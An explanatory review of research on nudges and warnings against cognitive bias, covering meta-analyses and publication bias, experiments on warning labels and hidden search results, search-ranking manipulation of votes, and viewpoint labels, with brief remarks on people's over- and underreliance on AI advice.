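# Nudges and warnings against cognitive bias: evidence from web search and phishing, and its bearing on reliance on AI advice

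## What is a nudge, and how strong are nudges in general?

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices while leaving every option available and easy to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments have since set up more than 200 teams to apply behavioural science to areas such as vaccination, saving and paying fines. Software designers also use nudges. Researchers have tried them on web search, where people tend to click results that agree with them, and on phishing, in which fraudulent emails imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. A newer use is with people who take advice from AI systems and sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

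Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (quoted by DellaVigna and Linos, 2022, in *RCTs to Scale*). Choice architecture means the surroundings in which people decide, such as the order of dishes in a canteen or the ranking of search results. A law against a product is not a nudge because it removes an option, and a tax is not one because it changes the price. Training is not a nudge either, because it works on the person and leaves the surroundings alone. The line between nudges and information is less clear. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, distinguish choice architecture from education campaigns but count nutrition labels and simplified wording as nudges.

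Thaler and Sunstein also wanted a nudge to serve the interests of the person being nudged. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, point out that airline websites use the same devices to sell travellers extras they don't need. On a strict reading, these uses are not nudges. In practice, researchers call both kinds nudges and treat the legitimacy of the steering as a separate question. Designers can't avoid that question by choosing not to intervene, because every list has to have some order.

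### Defaults, friction, warnings and boosts

A default is what happens, or what appears, if a person does nothing. For example, if the newsletter box on a checkout page is already ticked, a customer who ignores it gets the newsletter. By contrast, a clinic that books people into flu-shot slots without asking has not made vaccination the default, because anyone who does nothing stays unvaccinated.

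Friction is a small added effort or delay before an action, such as the second tap a phone requires before deleting a photo. A warning is a notice of risk, such as the banner a mail program puts above a suspicious message. The warning is targeted if the banner appears only on messages the program has classified as risky for the user. A banner on every message from outside the company is a general notice, which people have less reason to read.

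Designers often combine these. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, hid some search results behind a warning label until users clicked a button. They call this obfuscation. It combines a default (the result stays hidden), friction (the extra click) and a warning (the text). If people then click less, we can't tell from that alone which part caused the change.

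Hansen and Jespersen classify nudges along two dimensions, and Caraban and colleagues applied this classification to interfaces in 2019. The first dimension is the kind of thinking a nudge works through. Automatic nudges rely on simple cues and people's habit of taking the easy route, while reflective nudges prompt people to stop and weigh reasons. The second dimension is visibility. A nudge is transparent if people can see the steering and its purpose, and hidden if they can't.

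Rieger and colleagues class a warning label as reflective and transparent. Obfuscation adds an automatic element, also transparent: the user can see that something is missing and a button brings it back, but many people won't bother. Not every default is so open. A ticked box at the bottom of a long form works on people who never notice it, and that puts it among the hidden nudges. Friction can land on either side of the line between automatic and reflective. An extra click with no explanation puts people off through effort alone, whereas a ten-second pause beside the sender's real address gives them something to think about. (A nudge can even be reflective and hidden. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate does get the patient thinking, but within a framing that the patient may not notice.)

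The scheme describes how designers expect a nudge to work, but people may respond differently. The 2026 review *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites work by de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel in which people's susceptibility to nudges depended on whether they already wanted the option. It did not depend on whether they were deciding automatically or deliberately, or on whether they had been told about the nudge.

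The alternative to all of these is a boost, which builds a person's own skill or judgement without changing how the choice is set up. Instead of a banner on a suspicious email, a boost might be a short lesson on how to find the real domain in a web address. The hope is that people keep the skill when the banner is gone and also use it in a messaging app that never had banners. The drawback is that they have to learn the skill and remember to use it.

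### The biases that designers try to counter

A cognitive bias is an error in judgement that pushes answers in a predictable direction. Biases can arise from mental shortcuts that save effort and usually serve people well.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Rieger and colleagues describe how it can affect every stage of a web search. People phrase queries in a way that invites a "yes" answer, click mostly on results that agree with them, and disregard opposing arguments.

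Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion seen. Buyers tend to value a house more highly when it is listed at 500,000 than when it is listed at 400,000. An AI system's estimate can also act as an anchor if a person sees it before forming a view.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation too readily and to discount evidence against it. An example is a driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. When people take advice from an AI, automation bias is hard to distinguish from anchoring, because both leave a person's answer too close to the AI's.

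### Better judgement, or less of everything

Suppose a worker receives 100 emails with links in them, 10 of them phishing. Without a warning, she clicks links in 6 of the phishing emails and 60 of the 90 genuine ones. Her employer then adds a warning, and her phishing clicks fall from 6 to 2. If she still clicks in 60 of the genuine emails, her discrimination has improved, which means she is better at telling bad items from good. If she now clicks in only 20, the effect is suppression, which means she clicks two thirds less on both kinds of email and is no better at telling them apart. A study that counted only phishing clicks would report the same two-thirds drop in both cases.

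Suppressing clicks on all links, including genuine ones, may be worthwhile if one bad click can take down a hospital's network and most of the genuine links lead to newsletters. Evaluations should still count the genuine links that people skip as a loss. With AI advice, the same problem appears as a trade-off between overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

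Applying a measure to items that don't warrant it can show whether it helps people choose or simply discourages them from using whatever it is applied to. Rieger and colleagues did this with search results. Labels alone reduced clicks on results that agreed with the user's opinion, but not on randomly chosen results. Labels combined with obfuscation reduced clicks on both. The labels, which are the reflective part, seem to have helped people choose, while the obfuscation, which is the automatic part, seems to have reduced clicks on whatever it covered.

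### How large the effects are

Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies with over 2.1 million participants, in areas such as food, health, energy use and personal finance. They found an average effect of d = 0.45, which fell to 0.43 after they corrected errors in the data and removed a few estimates from a retracted study. *How effective is nudging?* on erikgahner.dk describes this revision. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. At 0.43, a randomly chosen person from the nudged group has about a two-in-three chance of landing above the control group's average, compared with one in two if there were no effect.

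Nudges that rearrange the options had the largest average effect, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues call this group decision structure, and it includes defaults. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of defaults alone, by Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), which found an average of 0.68. The most famous case is organ donation, where registration rates were nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that register people unless they object, though other differences between the countries may have contributed. But the effects of nudges varied widely. From their data, Mertens and colleagues estimated that a new nudge could have an effect anywhere between −0.48 and 1.39, and that about 15 percent of nudges would backfire.

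The smaller studies also had larger effects, as one would expect from publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive and statistically significant results to be published more often than others. Mertens and colleagues judged the bias moderate and kept their main estimate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it severe. They reanalysed the corrected data with a method that averages over many statistical models of how publication bias arises, giving most weight to those that predict the data best. They ran it once on all the estimates and once on only the most precise estimate from each study.

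| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction, all estimates | After correction, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information (labels, feedback, social comparison) | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure (defaults, changes in effort) | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
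| Assistance (reminders, commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

For nudges as a whole, the evidence for and against an average effect was almost evenly balanced, so "no evidence for nudging" does not mean "evidence that nudging does nothing". The Bayes factor, which compares how well "no average effect" and "some average effect" predict the data, was 0.95, where 1 is exactly even. With only the most precise estimates, it leaned weakly towards an effect. For information nudges, the data favoured a zero average by about 34 to 1. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism.

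These results make it hard to use nudges to help people judge better. Defaults have the best record, but they work by making one option easier to choose, whether or not it is right in the case at hand. Warnings give people a reason, but most are information nudges, which have one of the weakest records.

### Why small published studies overstate effects

DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. Most of these trials had never appeared in any paper. DellaVigna and Linos compared the 126 usable randomised trials, which involved over 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. Every trial measured whether people took a particular action, such as getting a vaccination or enrolling in a savings plan. The average nudge raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage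 points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. Neither sample includes nudges that change the default option.

Sample size accounts for a good part of the gap, but only in combination with selective publication. If journals published every trial, the small ones would be noisy but right on average. The median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its group, and a trial that size could reliably detect (with 80 percent probability) only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formulas, that implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate had to exceed roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect of such a nudge is 1.4 points, most trials will find no significant effect. Occasionally an estimate will exceed 4.4 points by chance, and if only those trials are published, every published estimate will be at least three times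 too large. The median nudge in the government trials had about 10,000 people in its group, which puts the threshold near 0.6 points by the same arithmetic, so an accurate estimate of a 1.4-point effect would be significant.

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was one-tenth as likely to be written up and published as a trial with one. They calculate that without this selective publication, the journal average would have been 3.9 points. Selective publication therefore explains some 60 to 70 percent of the gap. Differences in the nudges explain most of the rest, since the academic trials more often used face-to-face contact and redesigned the choice.

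Research on climate-friendly behaviour shows the same pattern. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from field studies. Before any correction, studies with fewer than 100 people per group had an average effect of 0.34, while those with more than 500 averaged 0.03.

Selective publication also gives researchers a motive to p-hack, which means adjusting their work until the results are significant. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes a fast and a slow form. A fast p-hacker repeats the whole experiment until one run is significant, which always makes the published average less accurate. A slow p-hacker makes many small choices about outliers and cut-offs until the result crosses the significance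 threshold. Slow p-hacking can bring the published average closer to the truth when publication is very selective, because it adds results just above the threshold to a literature that would otherwise consist of results that were extreme by chance. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54 percent of the publication bias in the nudge data of Mertens and colleagues. They don't recommend p-hacking, since it can still fill journals with false positives.

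### What the newer syntheses add

Since 2025, researchers have pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses, but the estimated effect still depends heavily on how they correct for bias. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a synthesis by Hu and colleagues (2025) of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants, with an average effect of 0.27. One correction for publication bias barely changed the average (0.29), while a correction for the inflated effects of small studies reduced it to 0.004. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, a 2025 working paper on nudges, boosts and other measures whose abstract appears in RePEc's *nep-nud New Economics Papers* (2025), reports a corrected effect of 0.063, with a range of 0.044 to 0.08 and a lot of unexplained variation.

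Narrower reviews have found less favourable results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covered 89 studies of messages about what other people do for their health and found no effect after correction. Hardaker and colleagues concluded that the average climate intervention without incentives has no effect, and their data favoured that conclusion by odds of more than 60 to 1. But the odds fell to about even when they left out the models that relate effect size to study precision. The 11 estimates they classed as nudges proper were inconclusive.

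The sharpest objection to the near-zero figures comes from Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The corrections behind those figures assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve, and a bell curve centred near zero includes about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. But 91 percent of the estimates in the data of Mertens and colleagues are positive, so the models treat the missing harmful nudges as unpublished. Perhaps those nudges never existed. The published record would look much the same if the true effects were lopsided, with many nudges that do almost nothing and a few that do a lot. DellaVigna and Linos lend this some support, since they too found the bell-curve assumption too restrictive for nudge trials.

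Replication Index then averages only the positive side of the fitted curves and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages are of limited use, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, and a designer choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance which half it will fall in. A different method that doesn't use a bell curve gives 0.37 for the positive results, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. The same post also shows that some of the effect sizes in the data are odd. The largest, d = 3.08, comes from a canteen that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished the plate and so had identical scores, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. The effect was about 0.8 when measured by calories over the whole meal.

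This argument doesn't apply to the government trials, because nobody selected them for publication, and their average effect is small and positive. A letter or an email that asks people to do something probably has an effect of a percentage point or two, though defaults can have a much larger one.

Nudges also differ in how long their effects last. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the savings from letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' fade by 10 to 20 percent a year once the letters stop. By contrast, a worker enrolled in a pension by default stays enrolled without further nudging. The review proposes that nudges are better suited to such one-time decisions than to behaviour that people have to repeat despite competing demands. Nobody has yet tested this proposal directly. If it is right, nudges will probably work less well for email and AI advice, where each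 new message or recommendation calls for a new judgement.

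## Do warnings on search results reduce confirmation bias?

Alisa Rieger, Tim Draws, Mariët Theune and Nava Tintarev ran two experiments on whether a warning can make people's quick judgements about which search results to open less one-sided. The first, reported in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion* (2021), tested a warning label that also hid the search result. They then ran a follow-up that separated the label from the hiding, and published it in 2024 with a new analysis of the 2021 data. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data, which leaves much less room for p-hacking.

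### The task

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first gave their opinions, on a seven-point scale, on four topics: whether drinking milk is healthy, whether homework is beneficial, whether people should become vegetarian, and whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Only people who clearly agreed or disagreed on at least one topic could continue, and each was given one of the topics they felt most strongly about. They then imagined that a conversation with a friend or relative had made them curious about it and that they were searching the web to learn more.

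Everyone saw a single page of twelve real search results in random order. Six were in favour and six against, with two mild, two moderate and two strong results on each side. People could open as many as they liked, with no time limit. They also marked the results they would forward to a relative who wanted to form an opinion.

The 2021 experiment had three versions of the page. In the targeted version, a label covered the four results that agreed with the user moderately or strongly and left the two mildly agreeing results visible. In the random version, the label covered four results chosen at random. The third version was a plain page. The label warned of confirmation bias, advised choosing another result and linked to the Wikipedia article on the subject. To see a covered result, users had to click a button stating that they were aware of the risk, and the result then appeared underneath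 the label. Rieger and colleagues took the idea from warnings about online disinformation.

### What hiding the results did

The click figures come from the 282 people, out of 328 in the final sample, who opened at least one result. With targeted hiding, 34 percent of their clicks went to results that agreed with their views, compared with 54 percent with random hiding and 58 percent on the plain page. Targeted hiding differed from each of the other versions by far too much to be chance, but the difference between random hiding and the plain page could easily be chance. The results people marked for a relative followed the same pattern, with 47, 65 and 66 percent agreeing with their views. Targeted hiding changed which results people opened but not how many, which averaged about three on every version of the page.

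Random hiding covers agreeing and opposing results about equally often, so it would leave the agreeing share of clicks roughly the same even if nobody opened a hidden result. The 54 percent therefore doesn't show that random hiding had no effect. The share of clicks on hidden results is a better measure. These results made up a third of the page but drew about 10 percent of the clicks, and Rieger and colleagues found no difference on this measure between targeted and random hiding.

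Some arithmetic suggests that hiding four agreeing results explains most of the drop to 34 percent, and perhaps all of it, with little change in what people wanted to read. With targeted hiding, only two of the eight visible results agreed with the user. If people gave 10 percent of their clicks to the hidden results and spread the rest evenly over the visible ones, agreeing results would get 32.5 percent of all clicks (the 10 percent plus a quarter of the other 90). If people instead kept the slight preference for agreeing results seen on the plain page, the total would be about 38 percent. The observed figure lies between these two estimates.

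An early comparison hinted at the label's effect without the hiding. Half the participants marked results on a separate page after they had finished exploring, where the labels remained but nothing was hidden. They gave 21 percent of their marks to labelled results, against 12 percent for people who marked while those results were still hidden. Uncovering the results seems to have made them more attractive, though they still got less than their one-third share. This comparison is weak because the people on the separate page had already spent several minutes with the same results hidden.

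### Separating the label from the hiding

The follow-up used the same four topics with a new selection of results, and its analysis included 307 people. Rieger and colleagues divided them among five versions of the page, three of which were the same as before. The two new versions placed labels above results without hiding them. One labelled the results that agreed with the participant's view, and the other labelled four random results.

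| What the page showed | Clicks on agreeing results, 2021 experiment | Clicks on agreeing results, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing results labelled and hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Agreeing results labelled but visible | – | 41% |
| Random results labelled and hidden | 54% | 56% |
| Plain page | 58% | 53% |

The effect of targeted hiding replicated with new people and new search results (p = .004 against the plain page). This gives the finding some credibility, since many published nudges replicate poorly.

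Rieger and colleagues conclude from the 41 percent that a label alone is enough to reduce confirmation bias, but they give no p-value for the label against the plain page. Calculated roughly from the published averages and standard errors, the difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, which would give a p-value of about .02 if this were the only comparison. Rieger and colleagues corrected their other comparisons for having five groups. With the same correction, the p-value for the label is probably between .1 and .2, which is not significant by any usual standard. A true effect is still quite likely, but it could be anything from a couple of points to more than 20. The difference between the label alone (41 percent) and the label with hiding (34 percent) could also be due to chance.

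The follow-up shows much more clearly what hiding adds when the outcome is clicks on the labelled results, whichever side they were on. These results drew 24 percent of clicks when visible and 12 percent when hidden (p < .001).

The claim that labels help people choose, while hiding just steers them, depends on the results with random labels. Rieger and colleagues predicted that visible labels would reduce clicks only on agreeing results, and that hiding would reduce clicks on anything. If so, hiding should make a bigger difference when the labels are random than when they are targeted, which statisticians call an interaction. The data leaned that way (p = .02). But Rieger and colleagues were testing ten hypotheses and had set the threshold at .005 to allow for that, so the prediction failed by their own rule. Ten independent tests at the ordinary threshold of .05 would produce at least one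 false alarm about 40 percent of the time, even if none of the effects were real.

They report this in their results, yet their discussion and conclusion treat the difference between labels and hiding as established. The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* describes a common mistake of this kind, in which researchers find a significant effect in one analysis but not in another and conclude that the two effects differ. The proper test of whether they differ is the interaction, which did not reach significance here.

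Concluding that there is no difference would be just as wrong. If the true interaction were as small as the one observed, an experiment of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of passing the .005 threshold. The idea that people can see through a misplaced label but not through misplaced hiding is still a reasonable guess with some evidence for it.

### Reflection or effort?

If the interaction is real, Rieger and colleagues' explanation is that the label is a reflective nudge, while hiding the result is an automatic one that works through the effort of an extra click. A simpler explanation is that people can't judge whether a warning is right when the result is hidden. For example, a convinced vegetarian might see an article defending meat-eating under a label warning that it might reinforce her opinion. She can see that the label is wrong and ignore it. If the page hides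 the article, she can't tell that the label is wrong without clicking the button, and she may see no reason to click even if she is willing to make the effort. In their 2021 paper, Rieger and colleagues allowed that people might have trusted the warning instead of avoiding the extra click, though they thought avoidance more likely.

Rieger and colleagues' main evidence for avoidance is that 56 percent of the people with hidden results in the follow-up never revealed one. They take this to mean that many people ignored the labels. But the label advised people to choose a different result, so someone who read it carefully and took the advice would also never click the button. The 56 percent is high, but a fair number of people would have left those results alone anyway, since a person who opens three of twelve results at random has about a 25 percent chance of missing any particular four.

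Neither experiment included a page that hid results behind a neutral "show result" button, without a warning. Such a page would have shown how much the extra click matters by itself. Without it, the effect of effort can only be estimated by subtracting the effect of a visible label from the effect of a label that hides the result, and that difference also includes the effect of not being able to see what the label refers to.

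Rieger and colleagues also tested their explanation by comparing people with different thinking styles. A theory of persuasion called the Elaboration Likelihood Model holds that people who think a message through respond to its arguments, while others rely on superficial cues. If that applies here, labels should work better on analytic thinkers and hiding should work better on intuitive ones. The experimenters sorted people with a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a toothbrush and toothpaste cost $2.50 together, the toothbrush costs $2 more than the toothpaste, and people have to work out the price of the toothpaste. The tempting answer is 50 cents and the right one is 25. People with two or three right answers counted as analytic.

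In the 2021 experiment, analytic people seemed more willing to reveal hidden results and to open them. Rieger and colleagues had not predicted this, so they made it a formal hypothesis in the follow-up. In that study, 68 percent of intuitive people never revealed a hidden result, compared with 47 percent of analytic people. The test of whether analytic people clicked the button more often again missed the significance threshold (p = .014). Analytic people also opened more results of every kind (3.2 on average, compared with 2.4), so they may simply have been more thorough.

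The more direct test was whether hiding reduced clicks on labelled results more for intuitive people than for analytic ones. There was no sign of such a difference (p = .85). Rieger and colleagues attributed the weak results on thinking style to noisy data and strict thresholds. Noise could well have masked a modest difference, but a strict threshold can't explain a p-value of .85. Dividing the warnings into reflective labels and automatic hiding is a sensible way to describe the designs, but so far there is little evidence that it also describes how people were thinking.

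### Who the results apply to

The 2021 click analysis excluded 228 of the 510 people recruited, and the follow-up excluded 174 of 481. Some had no strong opinion on any topic, and excluding them doesn't bias the comparison because their opinions were recorded before they saw a results page. But 168 people across the two experiments were excluded for spending less than a minute on the page, and another 110 for opening nothing. These two groups make up more than a quarter of everyone recruited. Excluding them could bias the comparison, because the version of the page they saw may have affected how long they stayed or whether they opened anything.

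Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable if researchers remove people because of something they did after the treatment began. Suppose that hidden results irritate impatient people, who leave within a minute. The hiding group then loses its impatient members while the plain-page group keeps them. If impatient people tend to open the first thing they agree with, hiding will look effective even if it changed nobody's choices. The bias could also run the other way, and researchers usually can't tell how large it is. Preregistering the exclusions, as Rieger and colleagues did, stops researchers from picking whichever rule gives the best result, but it doesn't make the remaining groups comparable. Montgomery and colleagues found that about a quarter of the experiments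 in three leading political science journals dropped people on criteria of this sort.

In the 2021 experiment, the final groups had 102, 100 and 80 people, and the smallest group saw the plain page. Differences that large can arise by chance, so they neither confirm the problem nor rule it out. Exclusions were hard to avoid because the outcome was the share of a person's clicks that went to results they agreed with, which can't be calculated for someone who opened nothing. Counting those results instead would have kept these people in the analysis with a score of zero.

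The one-minute rule also makes the sample less like the public. Rieger and colleagues introduced it to screen out people who were only there for the money, after finding that those who spent less than a minute in a trial run barely engaged with the page. The people they kept spent more than four minutes on the page on average. Many real searches take only seconds, and we don't know how a label affects people who search that quickly.

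Each person also did only one search. In ordinary use, people would see the label repeatedly and might respond to it less as they got used to it, an effect called habituation. The people who marked results on a separate page did see the labels twice, and seeing them again made no detectable difference to their marks. But the two viewings were minutes apart and the results were no longer hidden the second time, so Rieger and colleagues draw no conclusion about repeated exposure. A single page also doesn't capture how people rephrase a query after reading the first few results. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) makes this criticism of earlier work in general, and uses a simulated session of three queries instead.

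Rieger (2024) reviews these and related experiments in *Striving for Responsible Opinion Formation in Web Search on Debated Topics* and adds that participants may not have cared about the topic they were given. The behaviour Rieger measured was also often very noisy, which suggests that other factors influenced it.

Finally, the experiments depended on knowing which results agreed with each participant's view. Three crowd workers rated each search result from strongly opposing to strongly supporting, and the middle rating counted. They agreed with one another fairly well (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A search engine would have to rate results automatically for any query, and would also need information about the user's view. Rieger and colleagues suggest that it could start labelling once someone has opened several articles on the same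 side. It would sometimes hide the wrong results, and the random condition suggests that people would skip those about as often as the rightly hidden ones.

### Do fewer agreeing clicks mean a better opinion?

Half the results on every page agreed with the user, so a person with no preference would give the agreeing results 50 percent of their clicks. On the plain page, the figure was 58 percent in 2021, a modest bias, and 53 percent in the follow-up, which is indistinguishable from no bias given the standard error of 4 points. There was very little confirmation bias for the labels to reduce. At 34 percent, people were opening nearly two opposing results for every agreeing one. If the aim is an even balance, both the label alone and the label with hiding moved people further from it.

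One can defend the tilt because a person with strong opinions on school uniforms has probably heard the arguments for their own side and would learn more from the other. But that depends on what the person already knows, which the experiments measured only by asking people to rate their own knowledge. Rieger and colleagues concede that nobody can say what mix of viewpoints is right for a given user. This is an important difference from disinformation, where the aim is for people to believe no false stories.

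The follow-up also looked for effects beyond clicks and found none. Participants gave their opinion again at the end, and the size of the change did not differ significantly by which page they had seen (p = .18). They also estimated how one-sided their own clicks had been. The warning labels made no detectable difference to the accuracy of these estimates (p = .55), even though they explained confirmation bias and linked to an article about it.

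Another finding casts doubt on clicks as a measure. In the experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the opinions of the 104 people who opened no results moved towards the other side by 1.0 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for people who opened something. Those who opened nothing may have learned enough from the titles and short extracts. But part of the shift is probably an artefact, because the experiment admitted only people near the ends of the scale, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time whatever they had read.

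A later experiment without warnings gives a better idea of how clicking on agreeing results relates to opinion change. In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Kulane and colleagues, 2024), 255 people searched for arguments on whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. Before and after the search, they gave their opinion and judged 15 factual statements as true or false. Those who opened a larger share of agreeing results changed their opinions less (a correlation of −0.30, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). Some of this is because people with strong opinions both prefer agreeing results and rarely change their minds. Adjusting for opinion strength with the standard formula reduces the correlation to about −0.22.

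One-sided clicking is correlated with firmer opinions, but the correlation can't show that it causes them. Learning is arguably a better test than opinion change, because a person can have good reasons for not changing their mind. The correlation between learning and clicking on agreeing results was 0.12, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. If anything, people learned slightly more when they read their own side. Prior knowledge mattered more. The least informed people gave 66 percent of their clicks to agreeing results and the best informed gave 46 percent, so balanced clicking may partly result from already knowing the topic.

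## What else on a results page changes what people read or believe?

Hiding search results that agreed with people's views behind a warning changed which results they opened, but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Researchers have also tried adding alerts about biased rankings, labels giving each result's viewpoint, and warnings about disinformation to the page. Others have tried to improve people's search skills with exercises and a chatbot. Some of these interventions changed clicks and some changed beliefs, but few studies measured both well.

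| What researchers added | What people opened | What people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Banner saying that the ranking favours one candidate | No detectable change | Smaller shift in votes towards that candidate |
| The same banner plus a marker on each result | More lower-ranked results | Smaller shift still |
| Viewpoint label on each result | A more varied mix, though the evidence is shaky | No detectable change |
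| Small disinformation warning beside a result | Most people clicked anyway | Not measured |
| Full-page disinformation warning after a click | Most people turned back | Not measured |
| Exercise in intellectual humility | No detectable change | People rated themselves as humbler |
| Chatbot that coaches people in judging sources | Fewer people opened any result | No significant gain in correct answers |

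### Alerts about a biased ranking

Undecided people tend to move towards whichever side the top search results favour, which is known as the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether an alert could reduce it. In the days before the 2015 British election, they recruited 3,600 people from 39 countries, 86 percent of them American. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said how they would vote. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and said again how they would vote.

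All participants could open the same 30 web pages, half favouring Cameron and half favouring Miliband, but the order differed by group. One group saw the pro-Cameron pages first, another saw the pro-Miliband pages first, and a third saw a list that alternated between the two. Within each group, a third of participants saw no alert, a third saw a banner stating which candidate the ranking favoured, and a third saw the banner plus a marker beside each result showing which candidate it supported. On the alternating list, the banner said that the results page did not appear to be biased.

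Without an alert, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0 percent. This increase is relative, so if 100 out of 200 people preferred that candidate before searching, 139 would afterwards. The banner cut the increase to 22.1 percent, and the banner with markers cut it to 13.8 percent. With 1,200 people in each alert condition, these differences are much too large to be due to chance.

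Epstein and colleagues report that only the alternating list eliminated the effect. This is nearly true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate who could gain votes. But the comparison does show that the order caused the shift, since the pages were the same for everyone.

The banner alone changed votes without a detectable change in reading. People who saw it spread their clicks and time over the results much as people who saw no alert did (p = .07 for clicks and .30 for time). The test compared averages for just 30 results, so it could have missed a modest change, but the simplest explanation is that people read roughly the same pages and gave them less weight. By contrast, people who saw the markers clicked on lower-ranked pages more and spent more time on them, especially around the 16th result, where the list switched from one candidate to the other.

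Epstein and colleagues also argue that noticing the bias protects people if there is an alert and makes them more vulnerable if there isn't. Without an alert, the 8 percent who commented on the bias shifted more than everyone else (68 against 37 percent), which gives some support to the claim about vulnerability. The results with alerts don't support the claim about protection. With the banner, people who mentioned the bias shifted somewhat less than the others (17 against 24 percent), but the margins of error overlap. With the banner and markers, they shifted slightly more (16 against 13 percent). People also chose whether to comment, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

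Every alert in the experiment appeared on a page that really was biased, so we can't tell whether the alerts helped people correct for that bias or would have made them distrust any page. Some people may have overcorrected. With the full alert, more people than usual moved away from the favoured candidate, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that they were reacting against an attempt to influence them. A banner that names the candidate also helps participants guess what the experimenters are looking for, which may have affected their answers.

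The participants were easy to sway. Most couldn't vote in the election, and they rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The next experiments suggest that people with firm views may hardly respond to the ranking.

### Viewpoint labels

A viewpoint label tells people which side a result takes, without advising them to avoid it. Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, tested such labels on 203 people with strong opinions about atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. A language model classified each result as against, neutral or in favour. Participants saw plain results, results with labels, or results with labels and an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. The top four results were either all neutral or all opposed to the participant's opinion.

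The outcome was click diversity, measured with the Shannon index, which is 0 if all of a person's clicks go to one category and about 1.1 if they are spread evenly over all three. When neutral results were at the top, average diversity was 0.24 on the plain page, 0.55 with labels and 0.63 with labels and explanations. When opposing results were at the top, diversity rose less, from about 0.52 to 0.64. Labels had a clear effect overall (p < .001), but adding explanations made no further detectable difference (p = .72).

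The more diverse clicks were not obviously better. The index treats "neutral" as a separate viewpoint, although a neutral article makes either no arguments or equally many for both sides. Someone who opens three neutral articles about school uniforms therefore scores 0, the lowest possible value, while someone who opens one article from each viewpoint gets the highest. On the plain page, many people clicked mainly on neutral articles, and part of the labels' effect was to move them to one-sided articles.

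Rieger reanalysed the experiment and found that labels moved clicks towards whichever viewpoint was scarce near the top of the page. When the top results opposed the participant, the scarce viewpoints included their own. On a scale from −1 (only opposing results) to 1 (only agreeing results), the average click on these pages was −0.61 without labels and −0.28 with them. Labels therefore shifted clicks towards results that agreed with the participant, which is the opposite of what the confirmation-bias warnings were meant to do. That may be reasonable when the top results oppose someone's view, but it means a designer has to choose between getting people to click on more diverse viewpoints and getting them to click on fewer results they agree with.

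More diversity can also mislead. Wu and colleagues point out that giving climate-change deniers and believers equal space can make a settled question look open. The same objection applies to alternating rankings, which make more sense for two election candidates than for the safety of a vaccine.

Neither the labels nor the ranking had a detectable effect on opinions. Wu and colleagues compared how far people's opinions moved regardless of direction, which could hide a consistent shift to one side. But Rieger's reanalysis took direction into account and found no difference either. This is some evidence that the manipulation effect is mostly a risk for people who haven't made up their minds. The task was also casual (finding out more after a dinner conversation), so a large change in strong opinions would have been surprising.

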